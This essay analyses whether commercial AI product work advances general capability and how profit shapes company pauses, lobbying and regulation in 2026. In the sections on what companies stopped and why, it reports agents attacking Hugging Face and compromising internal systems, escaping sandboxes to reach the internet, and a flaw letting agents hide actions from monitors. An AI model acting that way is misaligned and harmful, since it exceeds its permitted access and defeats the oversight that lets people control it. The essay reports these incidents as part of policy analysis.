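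MiniMax's training spending reflects commercial priorities. Denain and Wu estimate that about 40% of the money it spent on final training runs went to a single video generator, from a product line that brought in about a third of its revenue. Customers probably influenced GPT-5 too. OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not scale up the training further because doing so would have taken more time and market pressure was strong. Including experiments, however, OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

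OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But a company trying to build AGI and one trying to build the best office assistant could divide that money the same way, so the models are better evidence of whether work on products advances general ability.

### Improvement across many fields

If product work produced only narrow skills, each new model would improve on some tests and stand still on others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes it possible to compare models across dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use. The index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then finds the values that best fit the published scores, using the formula

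expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On this scale, the best model's ability rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI found that the best ability score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Developers' revenue began growing rapidly in the same period, which fits the first view, but so did the money they raised from investors.

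The rising index can't prove that ability is general, because it is calculated on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model. Better evidence is that models that do well in mathematics usually also do well in programming and science, even though the tests have little in common. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the largest pattern that remained after removing general ability. He found that some models were unusually good at acting as agents and weaker at vision and hard mathematics, and he called this "Claudiness" after the models that showed it most. Anthropic sells largely to programmers, so demand from its customers may partly explain the pattern. If so, that demand has slightly changed Claude's relative strengths without stopping it from improving at nearly everything.

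General models have also replaced some specialised ones. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a language model for finance on a huge collection of financial documents. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was not built for finance, did better than Bloomberg's model on several of the same tasks, though small models trained for a single task did better than GPT-4 on others. The comparison is clearer in mathematics. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. The following year, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit.

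General models haven't replaced specialised systems everywhere. The strongest chess programs are still built specifically for chess, and biologists use AlphaFold rather than a chatbot to predict a protein's structure. Specialised systems seem to last where the data look nothing like text or where speed is very important. Developers hope to make their money from office work, most of which fits neither description.

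### Skills built one at a time

The case against starts with reinforcement learning, which developers now use to produce many of these gains. A model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an environment, a simulated workplace with a task and an automatic way to check the result. It might be a copy of an online shop with a refund to process. Developers buy many of these environments from specialist companies. Erdil and Barnett helped found one such company, Mechanize, in 2025, so they now have a financial interest in the office automation they had argued would be worth more than research.

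A model that practises on a thousand such tasks may learn little else. Sutskever made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He also suspects that researchers design training environments with the benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

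The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued in December 2025 that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, developers are wasting money by teaching them to use spreadsheets and web browsers in advance. If models won't, he argued, then AGI is not close. This is a little too simple, because a company that expects such models in five years still wants to sell something in the meantime. But Patel does identify a kind of product work, teaching models to use particular software, that would contribute little to AGI research.

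Barnett, Erdil and their co-founder Tamay Besiroglu accept that models trained this way have generalised poorly. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) attributes this to the small amount of practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would finish in about six years, whereas the text used to train GPT-3 would take one person tens of thousands of years to write. Language models before GPT-3 needed separate training for each task, and GPT-3 needed much less of it. The three co-founders expect a similar change once models have practised on perhaps 10,000 years' worth of varied tasks. Their company would sell many of those tasks, so they have a financial interest in the prediction. The comparison with GPT-3 may fail, since a page of ordinary text covers a wider range of subjects than a simulated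 shop.

A developer might not need much generalisation to automate a lot of work. If training environments for one office occupation cost $10 million, environments for a thousand occupations would cost $10 billion, about half of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. A system trained in them could do a wide range of jobs, much like Drexler's collection of services. It would also be expensive to maintain, because someone would have to build new environments whenever a job changed. Whether it counted as AGI would depend on how it handled work that nobody had simulated.

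Real work has exposed such weaknesses before. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automated tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready for the projects to use. Typically it lacked documentation or proper tests of its own, or was poorly written. That model is now several generations old, and its successors write much better code. But training a model to produce usable work is harder than training it to pass tests, because an automatic checker can reward only what its designers have managed to specify.

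### The AAAI survey

Researchers outside the companies have mostly been doubtful. The best-known evidence is a survey in a report from a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 53% were in North America. According to van der Weij's summary, 19% worked for companies.

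University researchers have less money at stake in the answer than developers do, but some have spent their careers on methods that language models displaced and would naturally think those methods necessary. The question's wording also matters, because someone could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect language models to form a large part of the first AGI. Developers don't rely on scaling alone either, since they also spend heavily on experiments. Most respondents had little experience with AI agents that could work for hours, because few existed at the time.

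The 24 researchers behind the report said that current systems planned badly over long periods, couldn't keep learning, had no lasting memory of particular events, and understood cause and effect poorly. Customers would pay for improvements in nearly all of these areas. A law firm would like an assistant that remembers last month's case, and a manufacturer would like one that can run a six-week project. So the 76% could be right about scaling and the first view could still hold, as long as companies can sell each missing ability when they find it. The survey is stronger evidence against the first view if the missing piece is a new method that earns nothing until it is finished, as LeCun's critics sometimes say of his.

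Since the survey, models have changed most in how they handle unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

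On the same day, the foundation ran Astra with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session, and it scored 99.9%. Those features are useful for long office jobs, so they are a good example of product engineering that also helps with unfamiliar problems. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

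Doubters can point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version of the test but 0.37% on the third when that version was released. Near-mastery of one set of puzzles had given it almost no ability at another. Developers may then have raised their scores partly by training their models on similar games, even though the foundation keeps the scored games private. Still, few people who doubted current methods in early 2025 would have predicted a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months.

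### Tools that build their successors

Work on a product can also bring AGI closer without making the product more general, if AI researchers use it in their work. Programming tools are the clearest case. Anthropic sells Claude Code to software companies, and its own engineers use Claude to develop its next version. An improvement that helps a customer find a bug in a payment system will often help Anthropic find one in its training software.

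Early products can also change the result of the decision rule by lowering the cost of the general programme. Suppose a coding tool reduces that cost from $10 billion to $8 billion. The programme then needs to add only 1.8 percentage points to the chance of winning, instead of 2.2, even if the company never sells the tool. Selling it still helps, because customers pay for its development and find faults that the company's own staff would miss.

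The companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented internal data and argued that AI was already speeding up AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share had passed 90%. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) cites the updated prospectus as showing that the average engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

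Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. In September it said, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

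Writing more code does not necessarily make research much faster. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results take the other 60%. If programming becomes 45 times faster, the project still takes 61% as long as before, so it moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up the rest of the work too, and some of that depends on how many chips the company has.

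Anthropic's own checks are consistent with this. When it assessed Opus 5.5 in September, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In its updated prospectus in November, however, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, based on the models it expected to build. None of its existing models had been found to cross the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, although the evaluation was continuing. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away, because the data arrive late.

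Outsiders disagree about what the numbers mean. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he saw only continuing progress, which might or might not speed up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published its figures, so it had a reason to present the evidence favourably.

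Independent tests have been small. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers can't establish much, but the pattern resembles the one Demirer and colleagues found among programmers, whose output of code rose far more than their output of finished software.

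How far the process goes also depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a better tool makes research 10% faster, and the resulting models add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains total about 20%, and coding tools would speed up AGI research only somewhat. If the first 10% instead leads to a further 12%, and that to more than 14%, progress keeps accelerating. A company could then reach AGI largely through a product for programmers, even if that product never learned to do any other job.

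### What would show that the overlap had ended

Product work would no longer be contributing to general ability if new models kept getting better at the jobs customers pay for but made no progress on tasks they weren't trained for and didn't change the pace of research. This pattern would have to last for a year or more and appear at several companies, because one disappointing release could be a developer's mistake.

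The most useful measurement would be how much practice a model needs to learn something new. Suppose a model trained on accounting needs 1,000 practice tasks to learn to handle insurance claims. If its successor, also trained on law and logistics, needs only 300, work on those products has made it more general. If it still needs 1,000, the extra training has not improved its ability to learn. Developers could run this experiment now, but they have little reason to publish a bad result.

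Outsiders can look at models' first scores on tests that developers have not seen. If models that have mastered the older versions of ARC-AGI again score near zero on the successor to ARC-AGI-3, and improve only after developers have had time to practise, those who doubt that product work advances general ability will have a strong case. A first score of 40% would be very hard to explain as the result of separately trained skills.

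## How the incentive affects restraint and regulation

If work on products advances general ability, a law that limits AGI research will also limit what companies can sell next year. Baum took an interest in profit-research synergy mainly because he expected companies that earn money from their research to do more of it and to resist limits more strongly. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore suggested different policies for different institutions, such as review boards for universities and changes to financial incentives for companies.

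### Tobacco, oil and AI

In 2018 Baum considered how AI companies might resist regulation, using the history of other industries with profitable and dangerous products. From the 1950s, tobacco companies answered the evidence linking smoking to cancer by promoting the idea that the science was unsettled and governments should wait to act. Fossil-fuel companies later did the same with acid rain and global warming. Both industries delayed regulation by prolonging the scientific argument, without having to win it.

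Baum thought the method could work even better for AI far more capable than people. Many of the experts on such AI are also the researchers who would build it, as if tobacco agronomists were also the main authorities on cancer. Climate scientists can start from well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so honest experts may never agree. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people would read about the dispute.

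Baum did not regard such a campaign as inevitable. Industries have generally run such campaigns only when profits were at stake, and in 2018 it was unclear how profitable AGI research would be. Founders who hold a majority of a company's votes can also ignore shareholders who demand higher returns. Founders had this power at Facebook and Alphabet, but Baum wasn't sure they would use it, because leaders at both companies had already expressed scepticism about the danger. He also pointed out that a company could express concern instead, hoping to look responsible enough to avoid regulation, as polluters do when they advertise their care for the environment.

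That last possibility makes his account hard to disprove, because nothing companies say can count against it if they are protecting their profits both when they deny the danger and when they warn of it. What they have been willing to give up is more useful evidence.

### A dropped promise, and lobbying

Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 fits Baum's expectation. Since 2023, the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in a revision that took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When Anthropic made the promise, it had almost no revenue to lose. By the end of 2025, its revenue run rate was about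 $9 billion, up from about $1 billion a year earlier.

Still, the stated reason concerned rivals, and a company with no products could also decide that it was pointless to stop alone.

The industry has also put a lot of money into politics. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Sales were growing fast at both companies, so early profit can't by itself explain why their money went to opposite sides.

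### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to be contained. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, and the company shut down a service used for training on 20 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

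OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and resumed training after fixing the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

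On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He published another essay on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this essay as the second part of the first. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

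| | What stopped | What continued | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run | Sales of existing models, some research, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | Resumed, the largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales to customers | Resumed on 1 October |
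| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale since 17 November |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Sales and smaller research | On hold until January |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | On hold |

None of these measures took an existing product off the market. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, in the quarter when it paused training twice. The measures mainly affected research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference computing it covered. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese report on the summer pause, 刘 (2026) writes that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

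### Why stop while sales are growing?

The companies say they acted out of concern for safety, and they had reason to be concerned. When OpenAI tested its defences in September, its agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws that affected its products, but they had not checked this. According to Exame, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that some staff thought part of the next generation of models might never be released.

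Anthropic has also made bigger sacrifices than moving a date. It transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) sees such moves as a reason to take the announcement seriously. Amodei says that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, it gave up some sales, although he hasn't said how many.

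Managers who cared only about money would behave in much the same way, because they would fear liability and a bad reputation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might sue or take its business elsewhere. A company that sells agents also needs customers to trust the agents with their computer systems. Caution can help with hiring too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Rivals then become more interested in the practice. Baum's simple rule leaves out these cases, where profit favours restraint, though only the kind that recruits and customers can see.

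Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down for safety. Some online commenters described by 刘 suspected that a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus filed on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, and five weeks later Amodei was presenting it as an example to the industry.

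The pauses may also have been too short to cost much. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Delaying a model's pretraining from November to January can't affect sales until the model would otherwise have been ready. The delay could even raise profit for a while, because Anthropic has been short of computing power and chips that aren't training a model can serve customers.

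The delay would reduce Anthropic's revenue in 2027. Its annual revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If the delay set that growth back by six weeks, the run rate would be $15 billion lower, and the company would lose about $15 billion of revenue over the following year. That estimate is probably too high, because customers are still increasing their use of models already on sale. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

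I therefore think the decision to slow down came mainly from concern about safety, and that the low immediate cost explains much of the form the slowdown took. Neither company has yet had to choose between its safety standards and a large part of its current revenue.

### Who gains from regulation?

Both companies have also asked for laws. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Amodei's second essay sets out principles for legislation. Under these principles, companies would have to assess risks both before training a model and before selling it, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

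His most unusual proposal is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, thinks such rules would protect the largest companies. He argues that only they can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Compliance is indeed a smaller burden for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues more broadly that the story of a coming superintelligence comes from people in power and has little to do with scientific consensus.

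Self-interest explains some proposals better than others. Testing and paperwork would burden a small frontier developer more than a large one. The waiting period might burden Anthropic most, because it would slow the companies that rely most on AI to build AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A company seeking an advantage from regulation would probably prefer a rule that hurt it less.

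A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a different proposal, for flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. A limit well above today's models would not reduce OpenAI's current sales. OpenAI could also prefer national rules if they replaced stricter state laws. Amodei says he opposes broad federal rules that override state laws.

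The events of 2026 only partly support the comparison with tobacco companies. Like those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their products, but they described the harm rather than denying it, and they slowed some research. They have not campaigned to persuade people that advanced AI is safe, and their warnings have probably made regulation more likely. Baum suggests that companies might voice concern to look responsible. This is consistent with the two companies' warnings but does not explain why they would recommend binding rules, unless they expected to shape those rules.

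His point about founders has become more relevant. Before its share sale, Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to protect them from shareholder pressure, according to a headline from the Chinese outlet that published 刘's article. Those votes would let the founders accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but also reject a pause that other shareholders wanted.

### The cost of stopping alone

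According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic waited 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends because of pressure from investors, who want new models quickly so that the company doesn't fall behind. A company can reasonably want all companies to wait 90 days but refuse to wait that long if the others don't.

The imaginary developer described earlier earns $1.5 billion a month until rivals catch up with its model. If they catch up just as its next model is due, and it delays that model by six weeks while they don't wait, it loses $2.25 billion. The table assumes that the delay also lowers its chance of winning the AGI market by half a percentage point. It compares the total cost of the delay with the cost to a developer that has no product but the same chance of winning.

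| | No early product | Early product |
|---|---|---|
| Stops alone, AGI worth $500 billion to it | $2.5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Stops alone, AGI worth $50 billion to it | $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| All developers stop together | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Early profit nearly doubles the cost of stopping alone in the first row and multiplies it by ten in the second. It has much less effect in the last row, because the rivals' new models also arrive six weeks late and the developer keeps earning from its old one. A developer with a profitable lead may therefore resist stopping alone but still welcome a delay that applies to every company. Baum's prediction that synergy makes companies resist limits holds better for limits that apply to one company, or that stop sales, than for a limit on everybody's training.

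If new models bring in new customers, all developers lose some growth even when they pause together. A developer about to overtake the leader also loses its chance, which gives it a good reason to oppose the pause or cheat. Long contracts for computing power, such as Anthropic's with Google and Amazon, make a long pause more expensive.

A desire to win can keep companies racing even when they expect a bad result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first but raises the risk of catastrophe. When the market in the model is above a critical size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

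Suppose a company would gain 100 if it won the race to AGI without a catastrophe, and would lose 300 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Suppose also that a hurried AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. If the company wins, its expected result is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. If a rival wins, the company faces the same danger without the prize, so its expected result is −90. The company will therefore try to win, although it would do better, at zero, if nobody built AGI.

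Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the researchers behind the model, says in an article from UChicago Harris, his university's public policy school, that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Their calls for regulation could therefore be sincere even if they are self-interested. In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Limits on computing power may therefore help in one market and do harm in another.

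A developer with better motives may not solve the problem by itself. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* assumes that safe AGI is possible and that some funders will accept lower profits to get it. In its model, the company they fund still can't minimise the harm from unrestricted products that for-profit rivals release, because it can only compete with those products once they are on the market. This is a problem for Anthropic's strategy of influencing the industry as a leading developer, which requires the company to keep selling frontier models.

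Amodei writes that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than a year. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. While OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing restraint, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would reach AGI first.

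A common delay can work only if each company believes the others are also waiting. A law could set the penalty for cheating, and evaluators inside the companies could check whether a new model was already helping to build its successor. But a domestic law would leave foreign rivals free to continue. Taxes on AGI like those Naudé and Dimitri proposed would have the same problem, and companies could still collect untaxed profits from early products.

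Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its safety work is not far enough along in January. A few more weeks would do it little harm this winter, but each extension would bring it closer to the point where customers could buy a better model from another company.
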